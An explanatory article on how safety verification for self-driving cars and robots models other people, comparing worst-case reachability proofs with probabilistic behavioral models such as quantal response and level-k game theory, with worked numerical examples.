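# Worst-case and probabilistic models of other agents in safety verification

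## What does a safety proof have to assume about other people?

Safety verification is the attempt to show, before a system goes into use, that it will not do certain harmful things, or will do them only with very small probability. Chip designers and software engineers use it routinely, and researchers now want the same assurance for self-driving cars, household robots and other machines that work among people. For these machines, a proof about the machine alone is not enough. Whether a car hits a pedestrian depends partly on the pedestrian, so anyone who wants to prove the car safe has to state some assumptions about what pedestrians do.

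A safety proof can account for other people's behavior in two broad ways. The worst-case approach assumes that people may do anything they are able to do and requires the car to be safe regardless. Its guarantees require few assumptions but are often too weak to use. The probabilistic approach estimates how likely each action is and calculates the chance of an accident from those estimates. This gives useful numbers, but they are only as good as the estimates.

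Safety estimates based on testing also depend on assumptions about other people. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without its test driver having to intervene. Its maker might conclude that the failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This implicitly assumes that other drivers will keep behaving as they did during the test. If they get used to such vehicles and start driving more aggressively around them, the estimate may stop being true.

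### The model, the specification and the verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a family of methods called "guaranteed safe AI", each with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings, including how they respond to its actions. The safety specification is a formal statement of what must not happen. The verifier is a procedure that checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model, and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

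*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes ordinary formal verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ the system should have. Other people are part of the environment, so they are modeled in E. The output is yes or no, and a "no" typically comes with an error trace, a run in which the system violates Φ.

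Suppose Φ is the property that a moving car always keeps some minimum distance from every object. A "yes" then means that the car keeps this distance if it behaves as S describes and the objects around it behave as E describes. If a real cyclist does something that E excludes, the proof is still correct, but it does not apply to what happens next. Every proof about the physical world has this limit, and more careful checking does not remove it.

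The limit matters more as proofs become easier to produce. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Ammann wants fleets of AI agents to produce formal proofs at a scale human teams never could. She expects trust to rest mainly on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, which humans will still have to audit carefully.

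### Free choices and random choices

A model can represent an uncertain step as a random choice, which has known probabilities like the toss of a fair coin, or as a nondeterministic choice, which is a set of options with no probabilities. A proof must hold for every option in a nondeterministic choice. The term can confuse newcomers because "nondeterministic" often means "random" in everyday use.

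Researchers usually imagine an adversary who resolves the nondeterministic choices in the way that is worst for the specification. This adversary need not represent anyone hostile. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020), which describes a software tool for this kind of analysis, notes that nondeterministic choices can represent either an adversarial environment or a part of the model that its author has left unspecified. Pedestrians are usually closer to the second case, because the modeler doesn't know what they will do.

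A model can include both nondeterministic and random choices, as do the Markov decision processes that *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) surveys. Once every nondeterministic choice is fixed, only the random ones remain and ordinary probability theory applies. *Probably Approximately Knowing* (2020) credits this point to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli, and notes that Joseph Halpern and Mark Tuttle treat each way of fixing the choices as an adversary. A model with nondeterministic choices is therefore a family of probabilistic models, one per adversary, and a worst-case claim is about all of them.

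What a safety proof can establish depends heavily on what the adversary can see before it moves. *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* (Zilberstein, Kozen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a game in which a program flips a fair coin and an adversary tries to match the result. If the adversary has to commit first, it matches with probability exactly 1/2, whatever it does. If the coin lands first, the adversary has the same options but can match with any probability from 0 to 1, so the most anyone can prove is that the guess either matches or doesn't. Likewise, a simulated pedestrian who moves after the car has committed to a lane is a much harder opponent than one who has to choose beforehand.

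With those definitions, the two kinds of safety claim look like this:

> **Worst case:** for every behavior in the set, no failure occurs.
>
> **Probabilistic:** under this distribution, failure has probability at most δ.

Here δ is the safety threshold, the largest failure probability that the guarantee allows. It has to be stated with a time span, since a one-in-a-million chance of failure per trip is very different from the same chance per year. The worst-case claim requires only a list of the actions a person may take, while the probabilistic claim requires a behavioral model, a rule, usually fitted to data, that gives the probability of each action.

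A correct worst-case proof can mislead only if somebody does something outside the set of actions it assumes. A cautious modeler can always enlarge that set, because a proof that holds for a larger set also holds for every smaller set inside it. There is generally no equally safe way to adjust a probability distribution, because putting more probability on one action means putting less on another, and which of the two is dangerous may depend on what the car is doing at the time.

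Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition of a world model allows both worst-case and probabilistic models. The world model takes the current state and the system's action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. If that set always contains exactly one distribution, the model is purely probabilistic. If each distribution in the set assigns all its probability to a single outcome, the model is purely nondeterministic. Models that meet neither condition combine the two approaches.

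### Soundness, and how little it can mean

An upper bound on the probability of failure is sound if the true probability never exceeds it. A proof that failure has probability zero is a special case. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, where sound bounds first appear at level 9, above every form of testing. Even at that level, the guarantee is relative to the world model. It carries over to a real street only if the model leaves out nothing that matters, so they ask that the model cover all relevant future effects and, where feasible, overapproximate them by including more behavior than can really occur.

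Soundness alone is easy to achieve. "This system fails with probability at most 1" is a sound bound for every system, but it is a vacuous guarantee, meaning one that is true but useless. The guessing game produces a vacuous guarantee when the adversary moves last, because "it matches or it doesn't" is, as Zilberstein and colleagues point out, logically equivalent to "true". A proof that a car is safe provided it never moves is also vacuous, though it looks more substantial.

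### People as sets of behaviors

World models will often have to include human behavior, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of it that is both readable and highly accurate. They remark that such a model would amount to an artificial general intelligence. Developers may therefore have to choose between an accurate model that no human can audit and a readable one that predicts badly.

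One approach is to keep the world model readable and give up on exact prediction. The model lists a set of possible behaviors for each person, and the verifier has to check the specification for every combination of behaviors from these sets. The behaviors may themselves be random. For example, a set might include every behavior in which a pedestrian steps out with some fixed probability between 0 and 0.01, and a proof would have to cover all of them. An auditor can inspect a set like this by asking whether anything is missing, which is much easier than judging whether a fitted probability of 0.003 should have been 0.004.

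This seems right, but the value of the proof then depends entirely on the size of the set. If the set contains everything a human body can do, the proof may well be vacuous. If it contains only courteous behavior, the proof is easy but doesn't cover how people actually behave. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow a single system to use rigorous models for its engineered parts and weaker ones for its social surroundings. That is sensible engineering, but the same proof can then combine a braking distance derived from physics with a guess about pedestrians, which makes the guarantee no more reliable than the guess.

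One objection is that the world is too complicated to model for a safety proof. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on some assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is hard to dispute. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing for models of people, because a system could get its way with humans by reacting to whatever they do, without any model that could bound the chance of a one-in-a-million action. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees on its research agenda but concedes that they "remain challenging to construct".

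Another of their replies is that a guarantee can take the model's own unreliability into account, and they give a simple formula for doing so. Suppose a proof shows that the system meets its specification for n steps, and suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε on each step. The chance that the model is right on a given step, if it has been right so far, is then at least 1 − ε. Multiplying over all the steps gives

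P(the specification holds for n steps) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 10⁻⁶ and a million steps, the right-hand side is about 0.37. A controller that updates ten times a second takes a million steps in about 28 hours of driving. If the model is wrong once in a million steps, even a flawless proof guarantees only about a 37% chance of staying safe for that long. Raising the guarantee to 99% would require an ε of about 10⁻⁸.

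The formula gives a lower bound. The real odds of staying safe could be far better, since most surprises on the road don't cause accidents, but the guarantee can't rely on that. A set of behaviors is wrong if someone does something outside it. It is harder to tell whether a distribution is wrong, because a single action, however odd, does not show that its probability was misjudged. Both approaches need a value for ε, and for human behavior there is no known value to look up.

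### Why traffic is harder than a device driver

Verification has traditionally succeeded for some systems with unknown environments. Seshia and colleagues give the examples of device drivers and cache coherence protocols (the rules that keep several processors' copies of the same memory consistent). The interface between each system and its environment was well defined, so engineers could treat the environment as nondeterministic, even including behavior that would never occur, and still get useful proofs.

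Rush-hour traffic has no such interface. Seshia and colleagues write that it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, let alone all the behaviors. An overapproximate model then tends to produce "too many spurious bug reports," in which the car crashes because the people around it did something no real people would do. Engineers can't find the genuine faults among them. Models of human behavior can be learned from data instead, but their accuracy depends on the quality of that data and on which features the designer thought to include. Seshia and colleagues therefore want the model to include any uncertainty in the learned numbers explicitly, so that verification has to account for it.

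They also suggest that the designer look for assumptions about the environment that would be sufficient for the proof, instead of writing down E and hoping that it is right. The system then monitors those assumptions while it runs. Ideally they would be the weakest sufficient assumptions, but they must also be easy to monitor, so the designer may have to settle for stronger ones. How much monitoring helps depends on how much warning it gives. A monitor can detect that traffic has become denser than the proof allows early enough for the car to slow down. But if the proof assumes that two people never step into the road together, both are already in the road by the time the monitor detects a violation.

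Ammann keeps run-time monitoring as an additional layer of defense and wants a mathematical framework that can represent uncertainty both with and without probabilities. But the programme initially focuses on cybersecurity, and robotics in human environments appears only in a long list of example applications.

### Ten people at a curb

A small example shows how much the two kinds of assumption can differ. A car drives past ten people standing at a curb. It can avoid any one person who steps out, but if two or more step out at once, it hits somebody. Each person either steps out or stays, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns. The car hits nobody in 11 of them (the one where everybody stays and the ten where exactly one person steps out) and hits somebody in the other 1,013.

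If all ten may do anything, the adversary picks the worst pattern:

worst-case collision probability = maximum over all 1,024 patterns = 1.

The number of bad patterns plays no role. A single one would have given the same answer.

Now suppose instead that each person steps out with probability 0.001, independently of the others. Then

P(nobody steps out) = 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.990045

P(exactly one steps out) = 10 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹ ≈ 0.009910

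P(collision) = 1 − 0.990045 − 0.009910 ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻⁵.

That is about one collision in 22,000 passes. Whether this is acceptable depends on the time span, since a car that makes ten such passes a day has roughly a 15% chance of at least one collision within a year. Still, an engineer can use the number to work out how much the risk falls if the car slows down or moves over a lane.

The two calculations use the same car and street, but their results differ by a factor of more than 20,000. The worst-case figure of 1 is vacuous, and the car can improve on it only by not passing the group. The smaller figure depends on the assumed probability of 0.001 and on the assumption that people act independently, but a bus pulling up across the road could give all ten the same reason to run. Most practical work on verifying machines around people uses models that fall between these two. An engineer might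 cap how many of the ten can step out, or assign probabilities to some of their choices and leave the rest open.

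## What does a proof against every possible action give, and when is it empty?

US rules require aircraft flying en route to stay at least five miles apart horizontally. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that one aircraft can keep that distance from another, whatever the second pilot does. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) treats this as a game between two players. Player 1 flies the first aircraft and tries to stay clear. Player 2, the adversary, flies the second and tries to get too close, though the real second pilot may only be distracted.

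### Forward and backward reachable sets

A forward reachable set contains every state an agent could be in after a given time, starting from its current state and using only the actions it is allowed. A planner can then look for a path that avoids this set. A backward reachable set is computed backward in time from the collision. It contains every joint state of the two agents from which player 2 can force the collision, however well player 1 responds.

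The two methods can give different results for the same situation. Suppose a pedestrian ahead of a car may step left or right. The forward set covers both sides, so the planner finds no clear path. The backward calculation accounts for the car's ability to see which way the pedestrian goes and pass on the other side, if there is time. For this reason, *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes backward methods as generally less conservative.

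As in the coin-matching game, the result depends on what each player knows when it chooses. At each instant, player 2 knows player 1's current move before choosing its own, but it doesn't know player 1's future moves. Real pedestrians don't have this advance knowledge. Bansal and colleagues justify the assumption by pointing out that one of the other agent's possible actions will happen to be the worst reply to player 1's move.

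### From the equation to the safe set

Let x be the joint state of the two agents (their positions, speeds and headings). The state changes at a rate f(x, a, b), where a is player 1's action and b is player 2's, each from a limited set. Let g(x) be the safety margin, which is positive when the agents are apart and zero or negative when they collide. Time t runs from a negative number up to 0, so t = −3 means three seconds of the game remain.

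The value function V(x, t) is the margin that will be left at time 0 if both players play as well as possible from state x. At time 0 nobody has any moves left, so V(x, 0) = g(x). For earlier times, V satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation:

∂V/∂t + max over a of min over b of [∇V · f(x, a, b)] = 0.

The expression in brackets is the rate at which the margin changes when the players choose a and b. Player 1 picks the action that makes this rate as large as possible, knowing that player 2 will reply with the action that makes it as small as possible. A computer starts from the known values at time 0 and uses the equation to step backward in time.

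A simple case can be solved by hand. A robot and a person are d meters apart on an open floor, and a gap of 1 m or less counts as a collision, so g = d − 1. The robot moves at up to 1 m/s, the person at up to 2 m/s, and both can change direction instantly. The robot's best move is directly away and the person's is directly toward it, so the gap closes at 1 m/s. The equation becomes ∂V/∂t − 1 = 0, with the solution

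V(d, t) = d − 1 + t.

With three seconds left, V = d − 4, so the robot is safe for three seconds if the gap is more than 4 m. At 4 m or less, a determined person can catch it.

Now let the robot move at 3 m/s. The gap grows by 1 m/s, and with three seconds left V = d + 2, which is positive even if the two start in contact. The equation has only asked whether they are touching at the end. A safety proof has to cover every moment on the way, and Tian and colleagues use a version that does:

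min{ ∂V/∂t + max over a of min over b of [∇V · f(x, a, b)], g(x) − V } = 0.

The second term stops V from exceeding the present margin, so a later escape can't cancel an earlier collision. For the fast robot the solution is V = d − 1, so starting in contact counts as unsafe again. The states where V is zero or negative form the backward reachable tube. All other states are safe for the whole period.

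The calculation also produces a controller, since the action a that achieves the maximum is the one that keeps the robot safe. Tian and colleagues let an ordinary planner drive and switch to this controller only when the state reaches the edge of the tube.

The main practical obstacle is computing time, which grows exponentially with the number of variables in x. Tian and colleagues need five variables for two cars, so a grid with 100 points per variable has 10¹⁰ cells. A third car with four more variables would raise that to 10¹⁸. Tian and colleagues analyze one pair of cars at a time, but avoiding one car can put the robot in the way of another, so proving that each pair is safe does not prove that the whole street is.

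### What the proof still assumes

From any state outside the tube, the robot can avoid a collision for the stated time, whatever allowed actions the other agent takes. The other agent could force a collision from a state inside the tube, but that doesn't mean it will.

The guarantee depends on the limits the engineer sets on speed, acceleration and steering. The proof also needs the right equations of motion, which change when the road is wet. Tian and colleagues assume that the robot senses the state of both agents accurately at all times, so the proof doesn't cover a child hidden behind a parked van. The robot also has to act promptly. In *Predicting Stochastic Human Forward Reachable Sets Based on Learned Human Behavior*, Shih (2019) says the guarantee holds provided that the vehicle applies the best control as soon as a potential conflict arises.

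A proof against "every possible action" therefore covers only the actions its assumptions allow. A limit of 2 m/s for pedestrians, for example, includes brisk walking but not running, so whoever chooses it has already made a judgment about how pedestrians behave. A pedestrian who runs to catch a bus would exceed the limit.

### How fast the sets grow

Even with a limit of 2 m/s, a person may be anywhere within 6 m of their starting point after three seconds. A car that can brake or accelerate at 8 m/s² can end up 4t² meters ahead of or behind where it would have been at constant speed after t seconds, so its possible positions cover a stretch 8t² meters long. The figures below assume the car starts at 30 m/s, too fast to stop within three seconds.

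| Time ahead | Person: radius | Person: area | Car: length of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 1 m | 3 m² | 2 m |
| 1 s | 2 m | 13 m² | 8 m |
| 2 s | 4 m | 50 m² | 32 m |
| 3 s | 6 m | 113 m² | 72 m |

Over half a second, these sets are small enough to be useful, and a commercial product has relied on that. *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (Driggs-Campbell, Dong and colleagues, 2017) describes Volvo's City Safety system, which works below 35 mph. The system calculates everywhere its own car could be in the next 500 milliseconds and checks whether a detected object lies inside that set. The unpredictable human here is the car's own driver. According to the paper, at high speeds the set becomes too large and the system would interfere too often.

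Half a second is also too short to prevent every crash. A car at 35 mph covers about 7.8 m in that time. If it starts braking at 8 m/s² with an obstacle that far ahead, it still hits the obstacle at about 24 mph. A car braking at that rate can stop within the distance it covers in half a second only if it is traveling below about 18 mph. A system that aims to avoid all collisions at highway speed has to look several seconds ahead, where the sets are enormous.

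### Traffic as a collection of sets

Set-based prediction applies forward reachability to the road users around a self-driving vehicle. The vehicle calculates everywhere each of them could be and plans a path that avoids all those places. Tian and colleagues cite methods for cars (Althoff and Dolan, 2011) and mobile robots (Liu, Althoff and others, 2017). They accept that this approach is safe but say it often makes robots overly conservative, especially at close quarters.

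For example, suppose a self-driving car 5 m long is about to merge into a 60 m (two-second) gap between two cars traveling at 30 m/s. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² while the rear car accelerates at 8 m/s², the 55 m of spare room is gone after 2.6 seconds, whatever the merging car does. By then the rear car is going 51 m/s, or about 114 mph. Limiting its acceleration to a more ordinary 2 m/s² only delays the crash to 3.3 seconds. No real pair of drivers would do this, but a worst-case proof over four seconds has to cover it, so the merge is not allowed.

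Tian and colleagues measured the effect of this caution in simulation, using backward reachability with the full range of human controls. They ran 20 interactions for each of three kinds of simulated driver, in a roundabout and on a highway. There were no collisions. But even when the other driver responded rationally to the robot, the safety controller's average override score was 23.3 in the roundabout and 28.3 on the highway. They define this score as a number of time steps but discuss it as a percentage. In one example, the robot gave up merging in front of a driver who was willing to let it in.

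Their test on recorded traffic is more informative. For 200 interactions, they built the smallest unsafe set their approach allows by limiting each driver to the range of controls that driver actually used over the next two seconds. Real drivers still entered it. They attribute this partly to how they construct the limits and partly to the assumption that the other driver is trying to crash. I expect the second cause to persist however the limits are constructed, because people routinely drive where someone else could deliberately hit them.

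A better algorithm can't remove this caution. For a system with no opponent, *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) describes the value function's safe set as the largest that any controller can maintain. The exact solution of the two-player game also gives the largest possible safe set, since player 2 can force a collision from every state outside it. A larger safe set requires different assumptions. For example, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a rule set for self-driving cars, assumes that other drivers behave within reasonable limits.

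### The freezing robot problem

In crowds, this caution can stop a robot altogether. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, call this the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary maneuvers. In the table above, each person's possible positions cover 113 m² with a three-second horizon, so even in a sparse crowd of one person per ten square meters, the average spot on the floor is within reach of about eleven people.

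Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that even perfect prediction of each person's path would not keep a robot from freezing. As more people enter a fixed area, their paths take up more of the floor, until none is left for the robot. A few people walking shoulder to shoulder can block a corridor. Real pedestrians get through because they make room for one another, and a planner that treats their paths as fixed can't account for that. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) likewise lists both overly conservative predictions and the lack of a model of cooperation as causes of freezing.

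A worst-case planner is prone to freezing because it can never rely on anyone stepping aside. A probabilistic planner can also freeze if it predicts each person separately.

Trautman and Krause's alternative predicts the paths of the robot and the people together, and treats combinations in which two of them come very close as unlikely. They tested it on recordings of pedestrians entering and leaving a building. Trautman later tried this approach in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours, collecting data on 488 runs. Trautman and Patel, in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, give the share of unsafe runs for three of the planners:

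| Planner | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts each person separately | 126 | 63.5% |
| Models cooperation | 89 | 28.1% |
| Models cooperation and people's destinations | 108 | 19.4% |

All the planners consistently failed above 0.8 people per square meter. The separate-prediction planner was probabilistic, so these runs don't show how a worst-case planner would have performed. In one run, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way, which shows that evasive behavior can itself be dangerous.

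In later tests that Trautman and Patel describe, a planner trained by deep reinforcement learning also froze, while another kept moving but collided too often to be deployed. The cooperative planners do better because they depend on people making room, which means giving up the worst-case guarantee.

### The case for the worst case

The worst-case approach works best when the robot can stop quickly. A delivery robot moving at 1 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² stops in 0.2 seconds, during which a person walking at 2 m/s covers only 40 cm. The set of positions to avoid is small, so the robot can get close to people without losing its guarantee.

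A proof over a short horizon doesn't cover what happens afterward. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) points out that a backward reachable tube guarantees safety only for a finite time. One remedy is to require every plan to end in a set of states where the system can safely remain indefinitely. For a car, this might mean being stopped at the side of the road.

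A fallback maneuver puts this into practice. Before driving the next half second, the car looks for a plan that covers that half second and then brakes to a standstill, while avoiding everywhere others could be during that time. If it finds one, it drives the half second and searches again. If it doesn't, it brakes as specified in its previous plan, which it has already checked. The car therefore always has a verified way to stop and never has to predict traffic beyond its own stopping time.

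A car travelling at 15 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² has to look about 2.4 seconds ahead. At 30 m/s it has to look about 4.3 seconds ahead, and by then another fast car's possible positions could span more than 140 m. The fallback is still available at high speed, but the car may have to use it so often that it makes no progress.

The other advantage is that the proof needs no data on how people usually behave. Engineers can measure on a test track how hard a car can brake, without watching millions of drivers. The guarantee also holds under the change in driving habits that Dalrymple and colleagues warned about, as long as drivers stay within the limits it assumes.

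Even a stationary car is not safe against every possible action, because a truck can run into it. A safety proof for a fallback that ends in a standstill must therefore either assume that other road users will avoid a stationary car or use a narrower safety specification, such as one that forbids only collisions while the car is moving.

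## How are the choices of drivers and pedestrians turned into probabilities?

The calculation for the ten people at the curb used an assumed probability of 0.001 that each person steps out. The right value depends on the speed of the car, the size of the gap and how long the person has been waiting, so one measurement couldn't replace the assumed one. A behavioral model has to give a probability for every such situation, including many that nobody has recorded. Most of the models below assign each action a utility, a number for how good the action is for the person, and then add a rule for how reliably people pick the action with the highest utility.

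### Mistakes that become rarer as they cost more

In a quantal response model, better actions are likelier but people sometimes choose worse ones. If action a has utility u(a), the person chooses it with probability

P(a) = exp(λ × u(a)) / [sum of exp(λ × u(b)) over all available actions b].

When the rationality parameter λ is 0, the person picks an action at random. As λ grows, she comes closer to always taking the best action.

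Suppose a pedestrian values waiting at 0 and stepping out in front of the car at −3. She then steps out with probability

e^(−3λ) / (1 + e^(−3λ)),

which is 0.047 for λ = 1 and 0.0025 for λ = 2. Doubling λ cuts the risk about nineteenfold. The table also gives the collision risk for the ten people at the curb if each of them independently behaves this way.

| λ | One person steps out | Car hits somebody in the group |
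|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 21 | 1 in 13 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 91 | 1 in 195 |
| 2 | 1 in 404 | 1 in 3,700 |
| 3 | 1 in 8,100 | 1 in 1.5 million |

The collision risk falls by a factor of about 290 as λ rises from 1 to 2, because a collision requires two mistakes. Allowing for uncertainty in λ, as Seshia and colleagues recommend for any learned number, therefore makes the risk estimate much more pessimistic. An engineer who knows only that λ lies between 1 and 2 has to assume the risk at λ = 1, which is one collision in every 13 passes.

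The rarer the act, the more an error in λ distorts its estimated probability. Overestimating λ by 10% makes an act that people do once in a hundred chances look about 1.6 times rarer than it is, and one they do once in a million chances look four times rarer.

λ also depends on the units of utility. A value fitted to payoffs in cents has to be multiplied by 100 if the payoffs are in dollars. Pedestrians don't receive payoffs in either, and someone who only observes their choices can't separate λ from the utilities, since doubling λ and halving every utility leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A λ from one study therefore means nothing in another unless the utilities come with it.

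### A noisy pedestrian facing a noisy driver

The value of −3 is based on the assumption that the pedestrian knows how often the driver yields. Suppose stepping out is worth 1 to her if he yields and −9 if he doesn't. If he yields 60% of the time, stepping out is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−9) = −3 on average. The probability of 0.047 is then her quantal best response, a noisy reply to a strategy she already knows.

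But the driver's choice may depend on what he expects the pedestrian to do. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, solved for both players' probabilities at once. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player's probabilities are a quantal best response to the other players' probabilities. They proved that such an equilibrium always exists. With the exponential formula above, it approaches a Nash equilibrium (where no player could do better by changing strategy alone) as the errors shrink to zero.

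To see the difference, suppose that yielding costs the driver 1, while driving on costs him 9 if she steps out and nothing if she waits. Let p be the probability that she steps out and q the probability that he yields. With λ = 1 for both, an equilibrium has to satisfy

p = 1 / (1 + e^(9 − 10q)) and q = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − 9p)).

One solution is p ≈ 0.002 and q ≈ 0.27, where pedestrians almost never step out and drivers seldom yield. Another is p ≈ 0.72 and q ≈ 0.996, where pedestrians usually walk and drivers nearly always stop. A third lies between them. All three have the same payoffs and λ, yet pedestrians are more than 300 times as likely to step out in the second as in the first. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) follows the standard convention for picking one equilibrium, but behavior in a real town need not match the one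 it picks. A safety claim based on an equilibrium would also need evidence about local habits.

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that quantal response equilibrium alone, even with strong restrictions on the errors, can reproduce any pattern of behavior in any game of this type, so a good fit is no evidence for it. Fixing the exponential formula and a single λ makes the model testable, but the formula is a further assumption, and it determines how quickly the probabilities fall as actions get worse.

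### Drivers who think about other drivers

Quantal response equilibrium assumes that people judge one another's behavior correctly. Level-k models drop this assumption and limit how many steps of reasoning each person takes. A level-0 person follows a simple rule without considering what others will do. A level-1 person makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 person makes the best reply to level 1, and so on.

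If level-0 players in the crossing game choose at random, the level-1 pedestrian expects the driver to yield half the time. Stepping out is then worth −4 to her, so she waits. The level-1 driver expects her to step out half the time, so he yields. The level-2 pedestrian expects him to yield, so she steps out. If level-0 drivers always yielded instead, the level-1 pedestrian would step out. Each level above 0 picks one action with certainty, so the probabilities come only from the mix of levels and any error rate the modeler adds.

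Traffic researchers have defined level 0 very differently. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation* (Li, Oyler and colleagues, 2016), the level-0 driver stays in lane, brakes when the car in front gets too close and otherwise holds a steady speed. In *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2019), the level-0 driver is aggressive and assumes that everyone else will give way. A level-1 driver has good reason to overtake the first driver and give way to the second, so the same level can mean opposite styles of driving.

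Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, changed what people believe about others. In their model, a level-k person replies to a mix of all the lower levels, in their true relative proportions. The share of people at level k follows a Poisson distribution,

f(k) = e^(−τ) × τᵏ / k!,

where τ is the average number of reasoning steps. With τ = 1.5, about 22% of people are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2 and the other 19% higher up. The level-2 pedestrian now believes that 40% of drivers are at level 0 and 60% at level 1, so she expects a driver to yield 80% of the time. Stepping out is then worth −1 and she waits, although the level-k model had her step out.

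In this game everyone above level 0 waits, but the model still predicts that 11% of pedestrians step out, which is half of the 22% who choose at random. Camerer and colleagues call random choice at level 0 a "placeholder assumption". It gives every action some probability, so one surprising choice can't reduce the likelihood of the whole data set to zero. But with two actions and τ = 1.5, it also means that neither action can have a probability below 11%. Lowering that minimum to one in a million would require a τ of about 13, while Camerer and colleagues found that values between 1 and 2 explain the results of nearly 100 games. In this form, the model can't show that an action's probability is below a small safety threshold, even if it fits the data well.

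### Fitting the models to laboratory games

Researchers usually fit these models by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameter values that make the recorded choices most probable. They can test a model more strictly by fitting it to some of the data and checking how much probability it assigns to the choices in the rest.

Wright and Leyton-Brown ran this test on 13,863 choices from ten earlier experiments, covering 142 two-player games. They fitted each model to nine tenths of the games, scored it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this with many splits. The most accurate of the published models was quantal level-k, which combines levels of reasoning with quantal responses. They then searched through variations and found that a cognitive hierarchy with quantal responses did slightly better, with two parameters instead of five. They recommend starting from λ = 0.20 (with payoffs in cents)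 and τ = 1.12.

Nash equilibrium predicted people's choices poorly. In 82% of the games, every Nash equilibrium gave zero probability to an action that at least one person took. A safety proof that assumed equilibrium play would have treated those actions as impossible.

The fitted numbers also varied widely between studies. Camerer and colleagues suggested τ = 1.5 for the original cognitive hierarchy model, but Wright and Leyton-Brown used a larger data set and estimated it at between 0.70 and 0.76. At those values, nearly half of all players choose at random, compared with 22% at τ = 1.5.

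Even within one fitted model, λ can vary enough to greatly change how often a player is predicted to choose the worse option. In the quantal level-k model, typical estimates were 0.16 for level 1 and 0.56 for level 2. If one of two options is 30 cents worse, a level-1 player would pick it about once in 120 choices and a level-2 player about once in 20 million. Neither probability has much effect on the model's overall prediction, because the model also puts 32% of players at level 0. These players choose at random, which alone gives the worse option a probability of 16%.

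That may be a fair description of students playing for small change, but it is hard to believe of pedestrians beside a fast road. Raising the stakes in the formula does not help, because a λ of 0.20 for each cent of payoff makes a noisy but strategic player virtually certain to avoid a loss of even a few dollars. The laboratory work is good evidence that people make costly mistakes less often than minor ones and reason only a few steps ahead, but it provides no numbers that an engineer could use for a street.

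### Simulated drivers and recorded ones

Li and colleagues built their highway model to test self-driving car software. They used reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to produce level-1 and level-2 drivers who maximize a score for safety, speed, headway and effort. They did not fit these drivers to recorded traffic. They assumed that 10% of drivers are at level 0, 60% at level 1 and 30% at level 2, based on a laboratory study of coordination games.

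One of the tested controllers plans two steps ahead and assumes that the surrounding cars will hold their speed and lane. When all the other cars were at level 0, none entered the 6-by-2-meter safe zone around the controlled car. In mixed traffic with 20 cars, at least one entered the zone in 31.8% of the 200-second runs. Tuning the controller reduced this only to 27.5%, so the choice of driver model affected the measured safety far more than the tuning did.

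*Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory* (2020) compared similar simulated drivers with real ones. It used 15 minutes of rush-hour traffic from each of two Californian highways, US-101 (2,168 drivers) and I-80 (1,835 drivers). A statistical test checked whether each driver's actions were consistent with the model's probabilities in each traffic situation that the driver met at least three times. The best version of the model passed in 77% of situations on US-101 and 72% on I-80, compared with 34% and 15% for a model that gave every action equal probability.

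That is clearly better than random choice, and the simulated drivers had not been fitted to either recording, although the US-101 data helped define their actions and what they could observe. But passing meant only that the data did not contradict the model, which is easy with three observations. When the test required at least five, the pass rates fell to 73% and 64%. The researchers also raised every probability below 0.01 to about 0.01 before comparing, so the test couldn't distinguish an action drivers take once in a hundred situations from one they take once in a million. The paper cites a US average of two crashes per million miles. At that rate, each of the 2,168 drivers would have to drive about 230 miles before the group could expect one crash.

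*Hierarchical Learned Risk-Aware Planning Framework for Human Driving Modeling* (2024) measured how often a driver model predicted lane changes correctly. The researchers fitted the model to half of a set of highway recordings and tested it on about 1,000 lane changes from the other half. Two seconds before each lane change, they replaced the real car with a simulated one and checked whether it moved into the same lane within four seconds. It did so 81% of the time. For comparison, they list models trained only to predict lane changes, whose accuracies ranged from 47% to 91%. The most accurate was a neural network.

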